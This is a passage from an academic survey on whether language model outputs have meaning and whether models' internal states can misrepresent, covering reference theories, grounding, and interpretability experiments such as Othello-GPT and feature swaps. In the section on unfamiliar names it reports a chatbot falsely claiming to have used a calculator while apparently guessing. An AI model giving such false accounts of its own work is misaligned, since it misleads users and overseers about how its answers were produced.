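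Externalists about meaning attribute the difference between Luke and the ants to the history of the word. Luke got "Peano" from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen also use two well-known examples from Hilary Putnam. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but when they call an elm a beech they still say something false, because they use "beech" for whatever tree the experts call by that name. In the other example, Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers has the chemical formula XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, speakers on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they were referring to different liquids.

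Applied to language models, the argument is roughly this:

1. What a name refers to depends on its history in a speech community, and doesn't require the person using it to have experience of its bearer or true beliefs about it.
2. The texts that models learn from contain names with such histories.
3. A model that learns from these texts belongs to the speech community, in whatever sense is needed to continue those histories.
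4. So the names in its output refer to what they refer to in the texts.

If this is right, the chatbot's "Colorado River" refers to a river because writers, surveyors and boatmen used the name before the chatbot did, and its sentence was false even if nobody read it. The octopus's "coconut" might also refer to coconuts, because the octopus got the signal from people who were talking about them.

The third premise is the doubtful one, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have established it. Language models could probably meet a requirement that members of a speech community be able to draw the usual inferences from a word, such as that an elm is a tree, because they are good at connecting words with other words. A more serious objection is that speakers must intend to use a word as their community does. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that small children refer to things without thinking about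 speech communities, so any such intention must be implicit. They leave open whether models can have it.

They also imagine Izzy, who spends his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano, which suggests that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But we picture Izzy as a human who wants to get out, so the example does little to show that a system without wants or intentions could join a speech community.

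In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend a version of externalism that doesn't require intentions. They describe a woman, Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her the network's roughly 150,000 connections and the arithmetic that produced the number, but the same network could have learned to predict people's favourite films if its developers had trained it on different data. Cappelen and Dever think the explanation lies in the network's causal history, in which its developers trained it on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its scores came close to those human assessors had given.

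For names, they propose that a system can refer to whatever was the dominant causal source of the relevant information in its training. Most of what people write about "the Colorado River" presumably comes from dealings with the river in the Grand Canyon, so the chatbot's sentence is about that river and is false. But Texas has its own Colorado River, which flows through Austin and does reach the sea. If the chatbot wrote the same sentence in a guide to Austin, readers would take it as true, but the dominant source of the name would still be the more famous river. The proposal therefore needs a way to let the source vary with the context.

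### The case for meaninglessness

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject externalism about model outputs. Their argument has two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produces it has suitable intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models don't have them.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is the kind used in sports, so they will naturally take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she said something false, because she meant the animal. Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either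 of them. Only the speaker's intention seems to settle which is meant.

They extend this to words that aren't ambiguous within a single dialect. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English, so a speaker's intentions help determine which dialect's conventions apply. Since any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, they conclude that no output means anything without such intentions.

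On this view, nothing determines which Colorado River the chatbot's sentence is about, or even that it is about a river. Readers give it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent English speaker wrote it. This pretence often leads them to true beliefs, so they can learn from a model. In the river case it leads them to a false belief, but the sentence itself isn't false. If the program deletes the article before anyone reads it, there is no false belief either. A reader who took the sentence to be about the Texan river wouldn't have misunderstood it, because it has no meaning.

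One objection to Mandelkern and Linzen relies on Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Kripke concluded that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he got it from. But the aardvark's owner breaks the chain linking the name to the emperor by forming a new intention, so the example doesn't show that the chain would also break if a user had no intention either way. Similarly, the case of the bat shows that Sita's intention can override the context, but not that context has no effect when there is no intention to override it. The other paragraphs in the chatbot's article are all about the Grand Canyon, which seems enough to pick out one of the rivers.

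Their second premise rests on how models process text. Tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. They add that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so it cannot encode that its vectors stand for words. Cappelen and Dever make a similar observation about SmartCredit but conclude that we must look to a network's history to find out what its numbers mean.

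The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that a model starts with. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains how a transformer, the design behind current language models, replaces each word's vector with one that depends on the surrounding words. In simplified form:

new vector for "Colorado" = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + ... + aₙvₙ

Here v₁ to vₙ are vectors computed from the words in the context, and a₁ to aₙ are weights that add up to 1. A word gets a larger weight if a vector computed from it closely matches one computed from "Colorado", as measured by their dot product. The model repeats this in many layers. In "Austin lies on the Colorado", the new vector includes a contribution from "Austin", and in an article about the Grand Canyon it includes contributions from other words. A model can therefore have different internal states for the two rivers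 even though their names are spelled the same.

This matters because Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require conscious or explicit intentions. They say a speaker has implicit beliefs about her words if she has internal states that correspond to the words and model what they contribute to the truth of sentences. Her implicit intentions consist in how these states lead to what she says. A language model meets at least part of this condition if it has separate states for the two rivers and these affect its sentences in the right ways. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that the states themselves could be interpreted in many ways. That is a fair reply, but it makes their second premise depend on what gives internal states their content, so describing tokens and vectors isn't enough to establish it.

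### Meaning from a shared language

A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, although photocopiers have no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this because the copy preserves a text that Carson wrote, whereas language models mostly write new sentences. But even if nobody had ever written the chatbot's sentence about the Colorado, people had used each of its words many times, and English has rules for combining them.

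Grindrod starts from this dependence on an existing language. He distinguishes theories of what gives mental states their content from theories of what gives words their meaning, and thinks philosophers have too often judged language models by the first kind. He doesn't find it plausible that these models have mental states with content, but he argues that we shouldn't infer from this that their outputs are meaningless.

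One theory he applies is Millikan's, which explains the meaning of words by their functions, as it does the meaning of a beaver's tail slap. People keep using "river" because it has often helped speakers and listeners coordinate their dealings with rivers. A model produces the word because of those earlier uses, so the word can have its usual function even if the model has no purpose in producing it. On this account, the function of the chatbot's sentence is to tell people where a particular river ends, and the sentence is false because the river doesn't end there.

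Grindrod also applies Gareth Evans's account of names, in which some people keep a name in use through their dealings with the person or thing it names, and others merely draw on this practice. People who raft on the Colorado River or survey it are in the first group, and someone who has only read about it is in the second. Grindrod thinks a language model can use a name as the second group does, but can't take on the first group's role.

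The sentence's meaning depends on the conventions of English speakers, so it might seem to have only derived intentionality. But its meaning doesn't depend on anyone interpreting this particular output, so the deleted article still contained a falsehood. This seems more plausible than saying that the same sentence, produced in the same way, becomes false only when somebody pretends that a person wrote it.

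However, a parrot that has learned to say "The Colorado River reaches the sea in Texas" also produces words because of their earlier uses. Grindrod agrees that merely reproducing the sounds of a sentence isn't meaningful use of language. So for his account to include chatbots but exclude parrots, something besides the history of the words must matter. An obvious difference is that a chatbot chooses and combines words to suit the question, but if that is what matters, meaningful use depends partly on how the chatbot works.

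Even if the sentence is false in its own right, the model may not be mistaken. Mandelkern and Linzen similarly separate what a model's words refer to from whether the model itself refers to anything. A system could produce a false sentence about the Colorado without having any state that is about a river.

### Grounding the vectors

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how those internal states, which are vectors that a model transforms by arithmetic, could be about anything in the world independently of how people interpret them. This vector grounding problem restates Harnad's problem for language models. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding and argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, solves the problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, summarises the other four as links to sensory or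 motor representations, to other words, to a body of knowledge, and to the common ground that speakers establish in conversation. Cojocariu agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions for referential grounding from function-based theories of content. First, a state must have suitable causal and informational relations to something in the world. Second, a selection process must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Text can provide the causal relations, because people write about rivers after seeing them, mapping them or reading about them. People learn about quarks and ancient cities through similarly indirect causal chains.

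Coelho Mollo and Millière think the second condition is easiest to meet through fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to make models helpful and accurate. Suppose this training rewards a model for correct answers about geography, and strengthens an internal state because it carries information about where the Colorado River ends. The state then has the function of carrying that information. The two also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough, especially in restricted domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps to predict the next move.

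Human raters, however, can reward only what they believe is correct. If they all thought the Colorado ended in Texas, training would favour an internal state that matched their belief rather than the river. The state's function might therefore be to indicate what raters will accept, even when they are right. This is the same problem as with the frog and the pellet, because a single history of success fits more than one description of the state's function. Feedback from the world would help to distinguish these possible functions, for example if a model planned boat trips and training corrected it whenever a boat ended up in the wrong place.

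If a model does have a grounded state about the river, its false sentence can arise in more than one way. The state may represent the river as ending in Texas, in which case the model misrepresents the river and its sentence expresses that error. Or the state may be accurate and the sentence still false, because programs usually pick each token partly at random, so "Texas" can appear even when the model gives "Mexico" a higher probability. Similarly, Turing's machine could store the right sum and print a wrong one.

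Coelho Mollo and Millière think that an output can get its meaning from the states that produced it. They note that people could then misinterpret a model by taking its words to mean something other than what it represented. Suppose the chatbot's state was about the Texan river when it wrote the sentence in its article about the Grand Canyon. By Grindrod's standard, the sentence could still be false of the river in the canyon, even though the state behind it was true of the Texan river. This can happen to human speakers too, as when someone uses the wrong name for a person she is thinking of.

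### Images, feedback and action

The robot reply to the Chinese room proposes solving the grounding problem with cameras or a robot body. Training a language model with these would matter most to what its internal states are about. On the externalists' and Grindrod's views, it would make little difference to what the model's sentence means, because the words already had a meaning before the model saw anything. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, a camera would give the model causal contact with rivers but wouldn't by itself give it intentions.

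Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding those states. A model that processes images may learn only patterns of pixels unless its training selects states because they track what is in the picture. Even a model whose states track the river in photographs of the Grand Canyon wouldn't learn from the photographs where the river ends.

A body adds nothing by itself either. If engineers connect a language model to a robot so that it turns requests into commands for a separate controller, the model's states don't become about rivers just because the robot wades into one. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, and the robot's own body positions and movements together. Some of these systems' states survive training because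 they help the robot act successfully, which connects them to the world more directly than text does. In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they guide a machine successfully. A defender of the theory can accept that a controller's states have content too, since having content doesn't imply having a mind.

Action also makes it harder to say what has the content. Suppose the chatbot becomes part of an agent, a system that can search the web and save notes. It saves a note that the Colorado reaches the sea in Texas, then uses the note to book a boat trip from the Grand Canyon to the Texan coast. The note guides what the agent does, but it is outside the language model, whose weights haven't changed. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such cases belongs to the model, to another component or to the whole system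 over time, and suggest that different parts might acquire it in different ways.

They also consider that a model's states might have contents that don't match any human concept. For instance, a model might have one internal state that responds to both Colorado rivers, the state of Colorado and articles about rafting, because treating these alike helps it predict text. Its sentence about the Grand Canyon's river could still be false by the conventions of English. But the model wouldn't represent that river as ending in Texas, because it would have no state about that river in particular.

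## Testing neural networks for representation and misrepresentation

A chatbot's sentences don't reveal whether any of its internal states is about one particular Colorado River. But while its neural network runs, researchers can record every number it computes, change some of them, and see how the output changes. Neuroscientists can't do anything nearly as precise with a human brain.

The numbers that a layer of the network computes for a particular input are its activations. They are only lists of numbers, so researchers need some way to decide whether they represent anything. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science:

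- Information: the activations carry information about some property of the input.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

She offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

### How to test each condition

Suppose BERT, an early language model, has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the explanation, some of BERT's activations must represent words as nouns or verbs, and wrongly represent "waltzes" as a verb.

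To test for information, researchers train a probe, which is a small separate classifier. They run BERT on many sentences, record its activations, and train the probe to predict from them whether each word is a noun or a verb. They then test the probe on new sentences. Harding relates its success to a standard measure of information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property, h is the activation, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property without the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty given the activation. The probe's average error, measured in the same units, can't be lower than H(Z | h). If half the words are nouns and half are verbs, H(Z) is one bit, so if a probe's average error is 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about the part of speech.

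This measure allows for an imperfect correlation, whereas Dretske's notion of information requires a perfect one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if a state carried information in Dretske's sense whenever it represented something, it could never misrepresent. But an imperfect correlation doesn't by itself make the exceptions errors. The measure gives the same result if we swap the labels "noun" and "verb" throughout, so it can't determine which activations stand for which. Researchers have to work that out from how the rest of the network responds to those activations.

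A powerful probe may also learn to recognise nouns itself, from traces of the words in the activations. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels for the words. If it succeeds, it must be memorising, so such a probe's success with the real labels is weak evidence about BERT.

Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by reducing or removing it and checking whether the output gets worse. For example, BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". If the two probabilities become about equal after researchers remove the information about which nouns are singular, BERT was probably using that information. But the same change might also have damaged BERT's information about how the words fit together, so researchers need further probes to check that this information is intact.

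Misrepresentation differs from the absence of representation. If BERT's activations carried no information about parts of speech, they wouldn't misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb. Harding's test is to correct the state and see whether the output improves. Researchers would alter the activation until suitable probes classified "waltzes" as a noun, leaving everything else unchanged. The misrepresentation explains BERT's error only if BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

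Researchers can also make an accurate state false and check whether the output goes wrong in the expected way. This shows what effect a false state would have, whereas a successful correction explains a mistake the network made on its own.

Some philosophers leave out the third condition, misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own, so a test for representation needn't mention misrepresentation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which asks when a model has beliefs, calls the condition redundant for its purposes. These philosophers may be right about what representation requires in general, but the third condition matters most in a dispute about whether machines can be wrong.

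### A board that the network never saw

The best-known experiment on these questions uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can change the colour of discs placed much earlier, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what is on each square.

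In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "C5, D6". Its vocabulary had sixty "words", one for each square where players can place a disc. They gave it no rules or picture of the board, and didn't tell it that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on 20 million games that a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random, and another on about 112,000 championship games.

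After training on the random games, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers when the probes used the seventh of the network's eight layers.

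| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 |
| Nonlinear | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |

A linear probe can only add up the activations with fixed weights, while a nonlinear one can combine them in more complicated ways. The column for the untrained network is a control for the possibility that the nonlinear probe was working out the board by itself. If it were, it should have done well there too, because the untrained network's activations still contain traces of the moves.

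To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited the board. When training a probe, one adjusts the probe to fit the activations. They instead kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activation, L measures how far the probe's reading of x is from the board they wanted, and α is the step size. With this edit they could, for example, turn the disc on E6 from white to black and leave the rest of the board unchanged. In one case the network's next layer restored the original colour, presumably because it drew on unedited activations, so they repeated the edit in each later layer.

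The researchers tested 1,000 edits that produced boards possible in a real game and 1,000 that produced impossible ones. For each edited board with N legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's top N predictions, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors on possible boards and 0.06 on impossible ones. Measured against the same edited boards, its predictions from before the edits averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors. The edited network therefore predicted moves that suited the altered board, even when that board was unlike any in its training.

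In these cases, an internal state misrepresents the position in the game, and the network makes corresponding errors in its moves. There was usually no physical board, because a program generated the moves. The position is the one that the rules of Othello assign to that list of moves. People invented those rules, but once they are fixed, the position doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the activations.

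However, the experimenters created the false states themselves. A better test of whether the network errs by itself would start from its own illegal predictions, which made up 5.17% of the predictions of the network trained on championship games. If researchers found that its state represented one disc as the wrong colour, and correcting that disc produced a legal move, they would have explained a mistake the network made without their intervention.

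### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear, because linear probes did so badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) probed the same network and found that linear probes work well if each disc is labelled as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe for "black" fails because the same pattern of activation corresponds to black discs on one turn and white discs on the next.

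The network's internal state contained the information under either description, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. But the choice of labels affected what the experimenters concluded about the information's form, and it also affects what we say the state represents. "Mine" and "yours" seem to fit the network's task better, because whether a move is legal depends on whose discs are where. Li and colleagues' edits can't show which description is right, since turning a white disc black on a given turn also changes whose disc it is.

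*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that methods for finding a concept in a network often assume that it corresponds to a single direction among the activations, stays the same in every context, or is in only one layer. If an assumption is false, the method may miss a concept that the network does represent. A single concept may also have several representations.

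Labels can also mislead when two properties nearly always occur together. Harding thinks that if researchers can't change a network's information about one without changing its information about the other, it may be indeterminate which one the network represents. This problem arises when we ask whether a language model's state represents where a river ends or what people write about where it ends.

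The experimenters' labels don't explain everything, though. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report accuracies of up to 99% in what they call unsupervised grounding, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board. It would be surprising for such different networks to agree if the board came only from the labels.

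### A name that seems familiar

Othello-GPT does only one thing, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku is a general chatbot. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot, studied how it comes to give invented answers. They approximated the network's computations with a large set of "features", each of which becomes active in response to a recognisable kind of text, such as text about basketball. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the network produced an answer.

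Researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to it, and it declined to answer. A group of "can't answer" features was active by default whenever a user asked the model a question. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". The researchers could also make the model name a sport for Batkin by artificially activating the "known answer" features. It apparently picked the sport at random, and sometimes answered chess.

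The model can make a similar mistake without any interference. When the researchers asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The features for familiar names and known answers were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. This is close to Harding's test, because changing an internal state replaced a false answer with a better response.

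It is less clear what the original state was wrong about. The features were accurate if they mean "this name is familiar", because Karpathy's name is common in the text that models learn from, but false if they mean "the answer is available". The researchers chose names for the features based on what activates them and what they affect, and here these two kinds of evidence support different names. On Millikan's theory the state is probably false, because later parts of the network need it to distinguish questions the model can answer from those it can't. On a theory based only on what triggers the state, it would be true.

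The mechanism also explains only part of the model's behavior. Switching on the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get an effect.

Some false answers may not involve a false state of this kind. When the researchers asked the same model for the cosine of 23,423, its response included a claim that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. They found no sign of a calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing, though their method could have missed one. If it was guessing, it gave a false answer without any internal state that misrepresented the cosine.

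### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present a method that depends less on labelled examples. They looked for activations that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer l they computed

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

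The fraction measures how much a small change to the activation at layer l and position t affects the final layer at the same position or a later one, t′. They averaged this over a thousand pieces of text so that the result would reflect a general tendency rather than the effect of one context. By combining Jₗ with the model's usual way of turning its final layer into words, they could list the words that any activation tends to promote. They call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Its labels come from the model's vocabulary, but it can only find concepts that correspond to single tokens.

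When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens listed "spider", although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the "spider" component of the activations with the "ant" component, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across fifty prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, such a swap produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

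The "spider" component might already have contained a trace of the answer 8, in which case the researchers had only swapped one number for another. To check, they also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect in noticeably earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identifies an animal and then uses it to find the number.

One false state could also affect several answers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the model's internal state, it gave China's capital, language and continent in response to three prompts about France. Such swaps worked less consistently across the whole test, which covered sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The model's top answer matched the substituted concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. The swaps worked best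 for countries and worst for number words.

The paper also shows why Harding separates information from use. Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a concept into a part that the J-lens could detect and a remainder. The remainder accounted for about 93% of the variation in the vector, but swapping it brought the new word into the model's top five reports only 5% of the time, compared with 59% for the part the J-lens could detect.

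In another experiment, they gave the model an artificial mixture of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they were usually close to the activations for one country or the other. The network had settled on one interpretation of an ambiguous input, somewhat as a man who sees an unclear shape at dusk takes it for a snake.

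### False for one purpose and true for another

A false state in a language model can have a much narrower effect than a false belief in a person, who will usually rely on it in many situations.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it processed a question about the passage. The model then reported that the passage was in French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence they had inserted. They found the same pattern across eight passages.

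The model evidently has more than one state carrying information about the passage's language. The swap made one of them false but did not change whatever guides the model's continuation. We can say that a component misrepresented the language, but it is hard to say whether the model as a whole took the passage to be in French. Humans can be divided in this way too. A man may sincerely think women are as competent as men but give the difficult work to men. His case is puzzling for the same reason, but nobody concludes that he has no beliefs about women.

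Older results suggest a different kind of inconsistency. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a test in which someone finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and a good answer is that she wrongly believes it contains chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman changed the story to make the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 passed many tests of this kind in their original form but failed the altered versions, answering as if the person still couldn't see the popcorn.

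One explanation is that the model had only learned how stories about false beliefs usually go. But in 2025 Pi and colleagues found that many errors on Ullman's tests disappeared when the story stated that a transparent bag lets people see what is inside. The model may have been able to track beliefs but failed to apply the concept of transparency. If a model could define "transparent" correctly and still made this mistake, its definition wouldn't be connected to its predictions about people. We can't find the missing connection from wrong answers alone, and results for GPT-3.5 may not hold for current models.

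### Planets without gravity

A network can also predict something very accurately without representing what explains it. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on planetary orbits and asked whether it had learned anything like Newton's law. They examined how the network extrapolated from a small amount of new information, instead of looking for the law with an ordinary probe. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have quickly extended a few examples of forces to new cases as the law requires.

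The network predicted the planets' paths very well but didn't extrapolate as Newton's law would. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions of force and found a nonsensical law. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the failure persisted even with a network the size of GPT-2 and 20 billion tokens of training data.

This counts against inferring an accurate inner model from accurate predictions, but it doesn't conflict with the Othello results. The rules of Othello make it useful to keep track of the board, whereas a network can apparently extend an orbit without calculating any force. If the network had no representation of force when it learned to predict orbits, it didn't misrepresent force, just as a thermometer doesn't misrepresent humidity. The false predictions came when the researchers asked it for forces.

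Vafa and colleagues also found that models that tended more strongly to extrapolate according to the true law did better when adapted to new tasks that depend on it. So a network's lack of the law may show only on tasks that its training didn't cover.

### What someone who ties error to consciousness can accept

None of these experiments refutes the premise that only a conscious subject apprehends anything. Harding says that her conditions concern representation by a system's components, not by the system as a whole. A defender of the premise can therefore agree that one of Othello-GPT's states misrepresents a disc as black, and still deny that Othello-GPT itself apprehends the disc as black.

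A stricter defender will deny that the components have any content of their own. Harding counts a correction as an improvement if it raises the network's score on a task, and researchers choose both the task and how to score it. If they scored Othello-GPT on choosing illegal moves, correcting a disc would usually lower its score, and by her definition the state would not have misrepresented the board. Someone who follows Dretske or Millikan can answer that the relevant standard is the one that shaped the network in training, which later researchers can't change. But that is an argument for a theory of content, and both sides would expect the same experimental results.

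Gurnee and colleagues compare the states they found to a "global workspace", which may make their findings look more threatening to the premise. According to an influential theory in neuroscience, information in the brain becomes available for report and reasoning when such a shared system broadcasts it. But Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether their models have subjective experience. *J-Space*, an article that reproduces part of their method on an open model, likewise concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has experiences.

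In one experiment, suppressing the most active J-lens components made Sonnet 4.5 describe its own "stream of consciousness" in much more mechanical language. The same change made its descriptions of other people equally flat, for example when it wrote about someone opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. The components seem to help the model write about anyone's experience, so we can't infer from this result that the model has experiences itself.

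Swapping a single internal state made a model wrong about China or France in several related ways, and the errors could be predicted from what the experimenters had put there. This makes it harder to hold that when a machine goes wrong, only its printed sentence is false, and only because people read it as English. Defenders of that view could accept that the internal state was false, which would concede misrepresentation without establishing that any conscious subject was involved. Otherwise, they must explain the pattern of errors without saying that the state is about either country.

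## What it means to say that an AI system understands

Researchers made a language model answer questions about France as if the questions were about China. People might naturally say that the model understood some geography and that the researchers made it confuse the two countries. But people who say this may mean quite different things, and evidence for one claim can be irrelevant to another.

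### Four uses of the word

Someone who says that a chatbot understands how canals work may mean that it reliably answers questions about canals, including unfamiliar ones. We can check this by asking it such questions. Or she may mean that it has an inner model of canals, with states that correspond to locks, water levels and ships and that affect one another roughly as those things do. A chatbot might pass an easy test without such a model.

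Other people use the word only for a grasp that someone feels, as when they suddenly see how a lock works. *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) quotes Roger Penrose, who says he doesn't know what "intelligence", "understanding" or "consciousness" means, but thinks that in ordinary usage intelligence requires understanding and understanding requires some awareness. But ordinary usage is less uniform. A teacher usually says that a pupil understands fractions after looking at the pupil's work, without asking what doing it felt like.

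Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" offers a fourth account. Someone who takes this stance predicts what a system will do by working out which beliefs and goals it ought to have and assuming that it will act on them. A person playing chess against a computer can't trace its circuits, but she can assume that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. On this account, the chatbot understands canals if treating it that way is the best way to predict its answers. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a law article, argues that the stance used to be optional with software but has become a practical necessity with systems that adapt to their circumstances. That makes understanding depend partly on who is predicting, since an engineer with better instruments might not need the stance.

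The researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas suggests retiring the idea of "fake understanding" until somebody can distinguish it from the real kind. Ned Block had already proposed a way to distinguish the two in 1981.

### The imitation game and the giant table

Turing's imitation game was originally played by three people. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another room communicates with them by teleprinter to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for example by claiming to have hair nine inches long, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", so the machine has to fool interrogators as often as the man does, but it doesn't have to fool all of them.

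In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block objects that such a test depends too much on the judge. A prejudiced judge might reject an intelligent machine because of its style, and a gullible one might accept a stupid machine. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary once asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

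Block therefore improves the test before attacking it. In his version, a system counts as intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might type. He says "capacity" because an intelligent machine might choose to hide its intelligence. This version is hard to refute with examples of pretence, because although someone can pretend to be in pain without being in pain, it seems only an intelligent system could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

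Block's counterexample is a machine that answers from a giant table. In a conversation of limited length, people can type only a finite number of different things. Programmers could in principle write a sensible reply to each, and the machine would merely look up what the judge had typed so far and print the reply. It would pass the improved test for conversations of that length, but Block thinks it has no intelligence at all. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. That processing need not resemble ours. If Martians thought by very different methods, Block says, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason.

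Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but thinks its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner processes. He compares it to a man who woos someone with poetry that a friend is whispering to him. But we know the man is only reciting because we know where his words come from, and the judge at the teleprinter doesn't know where the machine's words come from. In a later essay, Block remarks that the same movements could be a throw or a dance to get rid of ants, depending on their mental cause. If "behaviour" includes causes of this kind, Ben-Yami and Block disagree less than they appear to.

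Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates how large the table would have to be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words. At about 1,300 bits for each reply, the table would need roughly 10⁴⁰³ bits, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block, whose argument requires only that the machine be conceivable. But it shows that a real machine that answers an open-ended range of questions well can't be looking up every answer. Good answers are therefore evidence of the right kind of processing, even if understanding doesn't consist in giving them.

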